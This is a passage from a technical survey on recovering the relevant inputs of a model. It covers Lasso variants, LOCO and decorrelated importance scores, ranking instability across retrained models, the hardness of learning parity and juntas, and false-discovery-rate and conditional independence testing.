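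Meinshausen and Yu prove that the Lasso's weights approach the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails, as long as no small group of inputs comes too close to linear dependence. Dropping the small weights then recovers the signs of the true weights, if the nonzero ones are large enough to stand out from the estimation error.

The *adaptive Lasso* is another two-step fix. It runs the Lasso a second time, penalizing each input in inverse proportion to the size of its coefficient in the first estimate. In the example, the penalty on the false input would be 26 times as high as on the others, and the false input would drop out.

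Tardivel and Bogdan found that, when the nonzero weights are large enough, thresholding can separate them from the rest if and only if every other set of weights that fits the noiseless outputs equally well has a larger total absolute weight. They compared the methods on 100 examples with 300 independent inputs, where chance correlations alone can break the irrepresentable condition. The ordinary Lasso could not recover the signs with more than about 10 relevant inputs, while the thresholded Lasso could do so with up to 25. With 20, the ordinary Lasso almost never succeeded, but the thresholded Lasso's success rate rose toward 95% as the weights grew. The thresholded Lasso also succeeded more often than the adaptive Lasso in their experiments.

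The investigator still has to choose the cutoff without knowing the true weights. Tardivel and Bogdan set it by adding artificial irrelevant inputs and seeing how large the weights on those inputs became. This idea comes from the knockoff method, which a later section describes.

### Importance that shrinks with correlation

An importance score can mislead even when we know its value exactly. LOCO ("leave out covariates") is the rise in the smallest achievable mean squared error when one input is no longer available. Dependence on the data is based on this same quantity. A leave-one-out effect changes an input and keeps the function fixed, whereas LOCO allows the function to change so that it can use the remaining inputs in place of the missing one.

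Let the average target be $g(x) = x_1$, and let $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. Without $x_1$, the best prediction is $0.99x_2$, and the mean squared error rises by only $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$. Removing an unrelated input with a weight of 0.15 would raise the error by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. That input would therefore rank above $x_1$, whose weight is 1, and more data would not change the order.

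In a linear rule, an input's LOCO score is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other inputs don't explain. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) calls the effect of the second factor "correlation bias". When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated, $x_1$ gets a low score. This is correct for prediction, because $x_1$ adds little once we have $x_2$, but a reader may take it to mean that $g$ barely depends on $x_1$.

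Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore ask what LOCO would be if the input were independent of the others. Write $z$ for the other inputs. Their decorrelated measure keeps the function $g$ and the separate distributions of $x_j$ and $z$, but combines the values independently:

$$\psi_0 = \iint \bigl(g(x_j, z) - g_0(z)\bigr)^2\, p(x_j)\,p(z)\,dx_j\,dz, \qquad g_0(z) = \int g(x_j, z)\,p(x_j)\,dx_j.$$

In the example, $\psi_0$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as we want. But $\psi_0$ depends on values of $g$ where there are no data. When $x_2 = -1$, a value of $x_1 = 1$ is 14 standard deviations from the expected value, yet the integral gives such pairs considerable weight. Estimates of $g$ there are extrapolations, and Verdinelli and Wasserman found that the confidence intervals were wide.

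They suggest assuming some structure instead, for instance that $g(x_j, z) = \beta x_j + f(z)$, where $f$ can be any function. The measure then becomes $\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j)$, and the investigator only needs to estimate $\beta$. This assumption makes up for the missing data, but estimating $\beta$ still takes more examples when inputs are near-copies of each other. At a correlation of 0.99, reaching a given precision takes about 50 times as many examples as with independent inputs.

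A cruder version first removes the other inputs that are highly correlated with the one in question. This would give $x_2$ a score of 0.98 in the example, because it would remove the input that $g$ uses.

In the later paper *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because removing its effect introduces other biases. They recommend dividing LOCO by the variance of $x_j$ that the other inputs leave unexplained. The result is exactly $\beta_j^2$ for a linear rule, but correlation can still distort it for a nonlinear one. For $g(x) = x_1^2$, the normalized score is 2 if the inputs are independent and 3.96 if their correlation is 0.99.

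An auditor with access to a network has an easier task because the function $f$ is already available. The auditor can calculate $\psi_0$ without extrapolating, by running the network on the $x_1$ of one case combined with the remaining inputs of another. However, the score may reflect the network's behavior on cases that never occur.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, aim instead to show which inputs carry the predictive signal, including signal that several inputs share. Their method transforms the correlated inputs into independent coordinates, measures the importance of each coordinate, and then distributes that importance among the original inputs according to how strongly each one varies with the coordinate.

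For $g(x) = x_1$ and normal inputs with a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives 0.51 to $x_1$ and 0.49 to $x_2$. Conditional Shapley importance gives the same values here. Nearly half the credit goes to an input that $g$ ignores, so the scores cannot identify $S$, and Du and colleagues warn against using them to select inputs. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. As the correlation approaches 1, the formula gives each input half the signal, but in Du and colleagues' example with exact copies, a different choice of coordinates gives each copy all of it.

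| Score for $g(x) = x_1$, correlation 0.99 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.02 | 0 |
| Normalized LOCO | 1 | 0 |
| Decorrelated importance | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.51 | 0.49 |

*iLOCO*, by Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), looks at pairs. It adds the LOCO scores of two inputs and subtracts the score for leaving out both:

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \text{LOCO}_j + \text{LOCO}_k - \text{LOCO}_{\{j,k\}}.$$

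Little and colleagues designed this measure to detect interactions, which make it positive, but they note that it becomes strongly negative for important inputs that are highly correlated. In the example it is $0.02 + 0 - 1 = -0.98$. From this value, an investigator can tell that the low individual scores miss something important, but not which input matters, since $g(x) = x_2$ would give the same value.

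A score near zero doesn't rule out either effect, because the two can cancel. For $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt6\,x_1x_2$ and normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, iLOCO is exactly zero.

### Rankings that change on retraining

So far there has been one function to explain. In practice developers retrain their models, and two equally accurate versions may rely on different inputs. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of inputs can have all of three properties when this happens:

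- It is faithful, which means that it places input $j$ above input $k$ for any model that gives $j$ the higher importance score.
- It is stable, which means that it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce.
- It is a full ranking, which means that it decides every pair and allows no ties.

The proof assumes that for some pair of inputs $j$ and $k$, one model gives $j$ the higher score and another gives $k$ the higher score. A full ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for the second model. But that model gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

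The argument relies mostly on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If swapping $x_j$ and $x_k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them in any model that favors $j$ gives a model that has the same expected error and favors $k$.

This argument doesn't require correlation, but correlation explains why *good* models rely on the inputs differently. Suppose the true rule is $x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are standardized and have correlation $\rho$, and two models have weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$. Each model's expected squared error is $0.5(1-\rho)$ higher than the true rule's. With independent inputs the difference is 0.5, and training on a reasonable amount of data would rule out both models. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 0.005, which may be too small to notice.

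Caraker and colleagues verified their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The central theorem needs no axioms beyond the assumption that two models disagree. The full collection of 305 theorems uses 16 axioms, including several about how boosted decision trees divide their splits among correlated inputs. A boosted model is a sum of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

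Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from these axioms, but only experiments can show whether real training satisfies them. At a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that the favored input gets 5.3 times as many splits as each other input in its group. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

To see how often rankings change in practice, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP score. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, as were 93% of the datasets with 20 or more inputs.

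A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of inputs is unstable, including a pair of unimportant inputs, so the 68% is not the share of rankings that change. Caraker and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound because a sample of 20 models is often too small to reveal a pair that truly changes order 10% of the time. But a pair can also be wrongly counted as unstable. In their own table, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold in 7.5% of surveys. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs behaved independently.

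In a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP score changed in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models. Of all pairs of inputs, 87% were unstable for small neural networks and 37% for boosted trees. Errors in estimating the SHAP scores explain little of the networks' instability. When Caraker and colleagues recalculated the scores of one fixed network 20 times, only 11% of pairs were unstable. Some of the variation among the tree models came from using different test cases, and the share of unstable pairs fell to 23% with a fixed test set.

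Correlation alone does not make a ranking of inputs unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of inputs had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but no pair changed order in the ranking because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

These results are about differences between models, and they don't show that SHAP is wrong about any one of them. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of refused applicants would get different main reasons from different models. Each reason could still be correct for the model that produced it. A bank normally uses one model, and that model's weights determine which inputs it depends on.

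Caraker and colleagues also conclude that an audit for reliance on a proxy for a protected attribute amounts to a coin flip if another input is highly correlated with the proxy and about equally important. This is true if the audit is meant to predict what the training procedure will produce next time. To make a claim about the model now in use, the auditor should examine that model, and the other models that training could have produced are irrelevant.

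Their remedy is to train many models, average the importance scores, and report a tie when two inputs' scores do not differ statistically significantly. In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced changes of order within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

However, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time for the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 means little because there were only 50 models, and so only one such average. According to Caraker and colleagues' formula, bringing the disagreement rate for this pair down to 5% requires averaging about 120 models.

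An input's average score across trained networks describes the training procedure and may not match any single network. If half of the networks use only $x_1$ and the other half use only $x_2$, the average gives both inputs the same score. An auditor who applied that average to the network in use would be wrong about both inputs.

### Reporting groups of inputs

When the evidence is not enough to distinguish two inputs, an auditor may still be able to draw a firm conclusion about the pair. At a correlation of 0.99, leaving out $x_1$ raises the error by only 0.02, but leaving out both $x_1$ and its near-copy raises it by 1. The auditor can then report that the output depends on at least one of the two inputs, but that the log is not enough to determine which.

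The wording used to describe a group of correlated inputs should depend on why they are grouped. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving the group's total importance, stating that the order within it changes on retraining, and describing its members as interchangeable. Calling them interchangeable suits a developer choosing inputs for the next model, because any member predicts about equally well. But they may not be interchangeable in a finished network. If the network computes $f(x) = x_1$ and the sensor behind $x_1$ breaks, the output will be wrong even if the sensor behind $x_2$ works.

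Pairwise correlations are not enough to form the groups. If one input is the sum of 100 independent inputs with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, but the 100 inputs together determine it exactly. A better check is to predict each input from all the others and measure how much of its variance remains unexplained.

Adding up the weights in a group can also hide a strong dependence. If a network computes $10x_1 - 10x_2$ from two nearly identical inputs, the weights sum to zero, but at a correlation of 0.99 the output still has a variance of 2 because the network amplifies the small differences between the inputs. The auditor should therefore measure the effect of leaving out the whole group, as LOCO for a set of inputs does.

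Some audits must identify the specific input a network uses, rather than a group of correlated inputs. If gender and occupation are too closely correlated in the log to tell which one the network uses, reporting "gender or occupation" does not answer the audit's question. The auditor then needs to find cases in a wider log where the two differ, or query the network with one field changed.

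## Interactions and neural networks

In a linear rule with independent inputs, an investigator can detect the effect of each relevant input by examining that input alone. Interactions can hide these effects. In the earlier example $f(x) = x_1 + x_2x_3$, the best linear rule gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ zero weight although the network uses both. To find such inputs, an investigator has to examine them in groups, and the number of possible groups rises steeply with group size.

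### Smooth rules of unknown form

Comminges and Dalalyan (2012), in *Tight Conditions for Consistency of Variable Selection*, worked out how many examples are needed when the form of the rule is unknown. Their rule $f$ has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, of which $s$ are relevant. They make two assumptions. The first is smoothness: for each input, the average squared slope of $f$ is at most a constant times $L$. The second is a minimum relevance $\kappa$ for every relevant input:

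$$\int \Bigl(f(x) - \int_0^1 f(x)\,dx_j\Bigr)^2 dx \;\geq\; \kappa.$$

If the inputs are independent and uniform, the left side is the expected variance that defines dependence on the data, so $\kappa$ has the same role as the smallest weight in a linear rule.

If $s$ stays fixed, recovery is possible when $\log d$ is small compared with $n$, as in the linear case. If $s$ grows, $s + \log\log d$ must be small compared with $\log n$, so the number of examples must grow exponentially with $s$.

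We can see why by writing $f$ as a sum of waves such as $\cos(2\pi k \cdot x)$, with one whole number $k_j$ for each input. Input $j$ is irrelevant exactly when every wave with $k_j \neq 0$ has coefficient zero. Because $f$ is smooth, the investigator can ignore high frequencies, but the number $N$ of low-frequency waves in $s$ inputs grows exponentially with $s$. The effect of one input may be spread over all of them, with each coefficient too small to detect. Comminges and Dalalyan therefore add up the squares of the estimated coefficients. Each estimate has a noise variance of $1/n$, so the sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2N}/n$. This must be well below $\kappa$, so $n$ must grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt N$.

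For $L/\kappa = 2$ and large $s$, their formulas imply that each additional relevant input multiplies the number of examples needed by 2.0 to 2.4, and ten additional inputs multiply it by 1,200 to 6,800. In the linear example, going from 10 to 20 relevant inputs only about doubled the Lasso's requirement. Irrelevant inputs still have a much smaller effect. With $s = 10$, going from a thousand inputs to a million raises the requirement by about 60%.

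These figures are for an idealized noise model. For ordinary regression with random inputs, *Tight conditions for consistent variable selection in high dimensional nonparametric regression* (Comminges and Dalalyan, 2011) proved a weaker guarantee, in which $n$ is proportional to $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. This guarantee also requires a known input density that is nowhere close to zero. Neither method is meant for practical use. The 2012 version, which tests every set of up to $s$ inputs, serves to prove that recovery is possible.

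### Parity

Parity is the extreme case of an interaction. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each an independent fair coin flip with value 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of five particular bits are 1. If we know only four of these five bits, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because changing the fifth bit changes the output. The output is therefore independent of any group of bits that is missing at least one of the five. Its correlations with single bits, pairs, triples and groups of four are all zero, and the best linear rule gives every bit a weight of zero.

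Yet a short log contains the answer. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five bits from 100. A wrong choice predicts each output correctly with probability one half, so it fits 36 random examples with probability $2^{-36}$. The expected number of wrong sets that fit all 36 is

$$\frac{75{,}287{,}519}{2^{36}} \approx 0.0011,$$

and the true set is the only one left with a probability of about 99.9%. No method could manage with many fewer examples, since each output carries at most one bit of information and picking one set from 75 million takes 26.

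A computer can check 75 million sets quickly. With 20 relevant bits among 1,000, 148 examples are enough by the same reasoning, but there are $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ sets to check. Linear algebra avoids the search. Let $a_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is relevant and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_dx_d = y \pmod 2,$$

and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove unknowns, solves for all the $a_i$. This takes a few more examples than there are bits. With 1,010 examples, the 1,000 unknowns have a unique solution with a probability of about 99.9%. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the running time is only polynomial in $d$.

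Noise ruins this method. Suppose that 10% of the outputs, chosen at random, are wrong. When elimination adds $m$ equations, the resulting output is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.8)^m,$$

which is 0.500007 for $m = 50$. The examples themselves have lost much less. An investigator who could check every set, and who picked the one that agrees with the most outputs, would need at most 113 examples for five bits among 100 and 460 for 20 among 1,000, again with 99.9% confidence. In the second case nobody knows a practical way to find the set.

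The best-known general method for noisy parity, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ time and examples, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari and Lin, 2026). If only $s$ of the $d$ bits are relevant, trying every set of $s$ bits takes about $d^s$ time. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that, even with unlimited examples, no known algorithm runs in time $d^{o(s)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $s$. Many researchers conjecture that none exists.

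The evidence for this conjecture is indirect. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a theorem about methods that see only averages over the examples. To learn arbitrary parities, they need exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones. But the theorem also applies to parity without noise, which Gaussian elimination solves easily because it works with individual examples. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, describes a similar failure in a related problem, where each example has only $k$ nonzero bits but any number of bits may be relevant. Two standard ways of predicting hardness declare that problem hard in cases where simple algorithms work. (*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) distinguishes it from the problem with few relevant bits, so Bangachev's improved algorithm does not carry over directly.)

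The limit on averages matters for neural networks because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights using averages over batches of examples. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, states that gradient-based learning cannot solve parity in polynomial time when any subset of the bits may be relevant. If the number of relevant bits is fixed and small, such as five, the theorem does not rule out polynomial time, but the power of $d$ may be high. So if an auditor trains a second network on a log and it predicts no better than chance, the auditor can't conclude that the inputs are irrelevant.

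### Other rules with few relevant bits

A function of $d$ bits that depends on only $s$ of them is called an $s$-junta. The relevant bits of many juntas are much easier to identify than those of parity. In a majority vote among five fair bits, each bit has a correlation of 0.375 with the output. With 100 bits and 500 examples, keeping every bit whose correlation exceeds 0.19 in size finds the right five more than 99% of the time.

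The hard cases combine the difficulties of both. Consider

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4x_5 \pmod 2.$$

No single bit or pair of bits is correlated with the output, and the simple linear algebra above does not work because of the product $x_4x_5$. An investigator could look at triples, since $y$ is correlated with the parity of the first three bits. Or they could treat each of the 4,950 products of two bits as an additional unknown and solve a larger linear system.

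Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio showed in *Learning Juntas* that one of these two approaches always works without trying groups of all $s$ bits. If no group of up to $\alpha s$ bits is correlated with the output, the function is a polynomial modulo 2 in which each product has at most $(1-\alpha)s$ bits. Checking the groups takes about $d^{\alpha s}$ time, and solving the linear system takes about $d^{\omega(1-\alpha)s}$, where $\omega$ is the exponent in the time $n^\omega$ needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices. The two times are equal when $\alpha = \omega/(\omega+1)$. With $\omega = 2.376$, the best value known then, the total is about $d^{0.7s}$.

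Gregory Valiant later reduced this to about $d^{0.6s}$. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) describes finding a substantially faster algorithm as a major open problem. Servedio (2025) still gives $d^{0.6s}$ as the fastest running time in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, and no better method seems to have appeared in 2026. For 20 relevant bits among 1,000, the formula gives $10^{36}$ steps, even without noise. Lange and Qiao (2025) point out in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that an investigator who can choose the inputs needs far less time, polynomial in $d$ multiplied by $2^{O(s)}$.

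For bits with an arbitrary joint distribution, *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) mentions a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(s)}$ on the running time, assuming a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis held that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with slightly faster algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which remains plausible. However, these replacement bounds cannot preserve logarithmic factors in the exponent. The junta bound may therefore not survive at full strength, because $d^{s} = 2^{s\log d}$ contains such a factor.

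The new algorithms do not affect the case for hardness on independent fair bits, because they do not refute the conjecture about noisy parity that it rests on.

### Selecting inputs with a network

If the form of the rule is unknown, an investigator can fit a neural network and penalize its use of inputs. The ordinary Lasso penalty is poorly suited to this. An input connected to ten units in the first layer drops out only if all ten weights are zero, and the Lasso shrinks each weight separately. The *group Lasso* instead penalizes the length of the whole vector of weights $W_j$ that leave input $j$, which pushes them to zero together. Like the adaptive Lasso, the *adaptive group Lasso* makes a second fit, with the penalty

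$$\zeta \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\lVert W_j\rVert}{\lVert \hat W_j\rVert^{\gamma}},$$

where $\hat W_j$ comes from the first fit and $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants.

*Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) proves that the adaptive group Lasso finds the right inputs with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. The proof assumes that the data come from a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them idle or duplicate. Only finitely many settings of the weights then compute the true rule, and all of them give the irrelevant inputs zero weights. A later result by Dinh and Ho, on the analytic networks described in an earlier section, covers deep networks and drops the condition on idle and duplicate units. They did not prove the same for the plain group Lasso, which, like the Lasso, penalizes relevant and irrelevant inputs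 equally. They expect that it may select the wrong inputs.

Both results assume, as before, that the true rule is in the fitted class and the input density is positive. They also assume that the network stays the same size as $n$ grows. They apply to the weights that exactly minimize the penalized error, which gradient descent may not find. The result for deep networks also doesn't provide a usable sample size, because the error of the first fit shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/(4(\nu-1))}$, where $\nu$ depends on the network and is generally unknown. Halving the error takes 16 times as many examples if $\nu = 2$ and about a million times as many if $\nu = 6$.

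Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid training a network to select the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, their method estimates a matrix with entries

$$A_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,(x_jx_k - \delta_{jk})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right],$$

where $G$ is the unknown rule and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The equality is Stein's formula, and it means that averages over the examples reveal average second derivatives of a function nobody has fitted. If input $j$ is irrelevant, its row in $A$ is zero. The method keeps the inputs that have large entries in the leading eigenvectors of the estimated matrix.

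The guarantee requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or about a million examples for 1,000 inputs, up to an unknown constant. A variant first screens the inputs by the diagonal entries $A_{jj}$, and the stated requirement falls to the order of $s\log d$. (The last round of screening keeps a number of inputs proportional to $n^{1/3}$. Since these have to include all $s$ relevant ones, $n$ must also be at least of order $s^3$.)

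A requirement of $s \log d$ may seem to contradict the exponential growth that Comminges and Dalalyan proved. But Du, Li and colleagues also assume that a certain matrix of average second derivatives has no zero eigenvalues, and this excludes the hardest functions. A few simple rules show what the method can and cannot detect:

| Rule | Nonzero entries of $A$ | Full method | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
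| $x_1^2$ | $A_{11} = 2$ | Finds the input | Finds the input |
| $x_1x_2$ | $A_{12} = A_{21} = 1$ | Finds both inputs | May discard both |
| $x_1$ | None | Fails | Fails |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | None | Fails | Fails |

They acknowledge the failure on linear rules and recommend ordinary correlation screening for them. The failure on $x_1x_2x_3$ is more serious for an investigator who suspects interactions because, as with parity, no single input or pair of inputs reveals the rule.

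The screening guarantee also assumes that the second derivative in each relevant input is large on average *in absolute value*. This assumption looks too weak, because the screening step uses the signed average, in which positive and negative values can cancel. For $x_1^3 + x_2^3 + x_1x_2$, both averages are zero, so screening can't distinguish the relevant inputs from the others.

### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

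Some networks seem to rely on few inputs even without a penalty on their first-layer weights. In *adversarial training*, developers alter each training image to maximize the network's error, usually changing no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, and train the network to classify the altered image correctly. Gradient heatmaps of networks trained this way highlight fewer pixels than those of ordinary networks.

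In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proposed an explanation. If every input can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change moves each one in the direction of its gradient or against it, and the output changes by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

Protecting the network against such changes is therefore similar to adding a Lasso penalty on the gradient at each training case. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for the first, which uses a single input. If the attacker's limit is instead on the overall length of the change, the penalty is on the length of the gradient and is the same for both gradients.

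Their theorem covers two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with a close variant of adversarial training and a penalty on large weights. As the numbers of examples and units grow while $\varepsilon$ and the weight penalty shrink at matching rates, a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the smallest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimizes the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity.

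The theorem explains sparsity only if several classifiers share the smallest loss. It also assumes that the data have positive density throughout the domain. Under this assumption, the best classifier for the cross-entropy loss, the most common choice in practice, is unique if it exists. The limit is therefore the same whatever the penalty, and any extra sparsity must come from $\varepsilon$ being larger than zero. With the absolute error loss, several classifiers can share the smallest loss, but they can differ only where both classes are equally likely.

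The experiments are more directly relevant to networks in use. Lunk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and examined existing networks for the larger ImageNet collection. Even a small $\varepsilon$, which left accuracy about the same, made the gradients smaller and raised the share of entries below a fixed threshold. Shrinking every entry equally would also raise this share. Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the gradient's overall size, is therefore more informative, and it also rose. As the explanation predicts, Hoyer sparsity did not increase with a stronger weight penalty or with training against attacks of limited overall length.

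A network with sparse gradients can still have a large relevant set. If it uses a few pixels in each image but different pixels in different images, $S$ may contain all of them. The penalty also doesn't favor one near-copy of an input over another. If a linear classifier gives two near-copies weights $c$ and $1-c$, the absolute values add up to 1 for any $c$ between 0 and 1, and the complexity term favors an equal split.

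### From the data's rule to a given network

The recovery theorems in this section are about identifying the inputs of the rule that generated the data. If the outputs in the data are diagnoses, that rule is the target $g$. The theorems then do not show which inputs a hospital's own network uses, however accurate that network is.

The theorems apply to a given network $f$ if the auditor replaces the diagnoses with the network's own outputs, since $f$ is then the rule that generated the data. Their assumptions must then hold for $f$ and the log. For Dinh and Ho's guarantee, the auditor has to fit a class of analytic networks that contains $f$, which rules out most ReLU networks. For Comminges and Dalalyan's, the auditor needs a limit $L$ on how steeply $f$ responds to its inputs. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $(L/\kappa)^{s/4}$, so with ten relevant inputs, a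 16-fold increase in $L$ means about a thousand times as many examples. Using the network's outputs also removes the noise, but juntas are hard to learn from random examples even without noise.

A network trained with a group penalty is a simpler case. If all the first-layer weights from an input are exactly zero, and the input has no other route into the network, the network cannot use it. An auditor can verify this from the weights without assumptions about the data. Dinh and Ho's theorem is needed only to show that the input is also irrelevant to the target.

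## Selecting inputs with a limit on false discoveries

Exact recovery of the relevant set is often out of reach, since a single very weak input is enough to prevent it. A more modest aim is a list that may miss some relevant inputs but contains few irrelevant ones. The usual measure of success is the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of wrong entries in the selected list $\hat S$:

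$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of irrelevant inputs in } \hat S}{\max(|\hat S|, 1)}\right].$$

A method that selects no inputs makes no false discoveries, so a low false discovery rate is of little use without *power*, the average share of the relevant inputs that a method finds. The false discovery rate is also an average over possible datasets, so the share of errors in any one list may be higher.

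### Conditional independence

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call an input *null* if the output $Y$ is independent of it given all the other inputs:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

In other words, $X_j$ adds no information about the output once we know the rest. Selecting a null input is a false discovery.

For a network with fixed weights, an input $X_j$ is null exactly when the output $f(X)$ does not vary with $X_j$ over the data once the other inputs are fixed. With those inputs fixed, $f(X)$ is a function of $X_j$ alone. If $f(X)$ is also independent of $X_j$, it is independent of itself, so it must be constant. Conversely, a constant output is independent of $X_j$.

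The definition also covers interactions. In the earlier example of two fair coin flips and an output that is 1 when they differ, neither flip is null, because each determines the output once we know the other.

### No test is valid for every distribution

A test of conditional independence takes $n$ examples and either flags $X_j$ as an input that matters or does not. A valid test at the 5% level flags $X_j$ with probability at most 5% for every distribution in which $X_j$ is null. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if the inputs are continuous and nothing more is known about their distribution, such a test also flags $X_j$ with probability at most 5% when $X_j$ does matter, however large the sample or strong the effect.

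The proof hides one input inside another. Suppose that in one case $x_1 = 0.83$ and $x_2 = 0.472916\ldots$, and that the output depends on both. Keep six decimals of $x_2$ and append the digits of $x_1$, which gives $0.47291683$. If we do this in every case, the new $x_2$ contains the value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ adds nothing once we know $x_2$ and is null. Yet no value has changed by more than about a millionth. A test that often raised an alarm on the original data would do so on the altered data too, where the alarm is false. (Some tests react to tiny changes in the data. For these, Shah and Peters consider many ways of hiding the digits and show that at least one of them deceives the test.)

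A question can therefore be identifiable and still have no reliable test. With an endless log, an investigator could determine whether $X_j$ is null, but at any finite sample size some null distribution looks almost the same as the true one. Ordinary independence is easier to test, because the investigator can shuffle one variable and see how large a correlation arises by chance. The theorem does not apply if the other inputs take only a few values, because the investigator can then test separately within each group of cases that share those values. But with 30 yes-or-no fields, the other 29 have about 537 million combinations, and most groups in a realistic log would contain at most one case.

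Hidden digits may seem far-fetched, but smooth functions can cause false alarms too. Shah and Peters developed a test, the generalised covariance measure, that predicts $X_j$ and the output separately from the other inputs and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. They tried it on data where $X_j$ is null by construction:

$$X_j = g_a(Z) + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = g_a(Z) + \text{noise}, \qquad g_a(z) = e^{-z^2/2}\sin(az).$$

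Here $Z$ is the only other input, and the two noise terms are independent. A larger $a$ makes the curve $g_a$ oscillate faster. If the prediction method misses the oscillations completely, they remain in both errors and produce a correlation of about 0.22, which is easy to detect with 1,000 examples. For each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000), Shah and Peters found a value of $a$ for which the test raised false alarms more than 5% of the time.

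Their test is valid for large samples if the product of the prediction method's two mean squared errors in estimating the true averages shrinks faster than $1/n$. An investigator may have good reason to believe that the method is this accurate on a particular dataset. But the test can miss interactions. For example, if $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and the inputs are independent standard normals, the errors in predicting $x_1$ and the output are uncorrelated, although $x_1$ is not null.

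### Knowing the distribution of the inputs

Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable when the distribution of $X_j$ given the other inputs is known. Candès and colleagues describe a simple test for this case, the *conditional randomization test*. The investigator computes any score $T$ for the importance of $X_j$, such as its weight in a Lasso fit. They then replace the whole column of $X_j$ values with fresh draws from its known distribution given the other inputs, leave the outputs alone, and compute the score again. If $X_j$ is null, the real column is statistically no different from the fresh ones. After $K$ repetitions the p-value is

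$$\frac{1 + \text{number of fresh scores} \geq T}{K + 1}.$$

The trick with hidden digits does not cause a false discovery in this test. If $x_2$ contains the digits of $x_1$, then $x_1$ has practically only one possible value given $x_2$. The fresh draws of $x_1$ therefore reproduce the real column, and the test does not select $x_1$.

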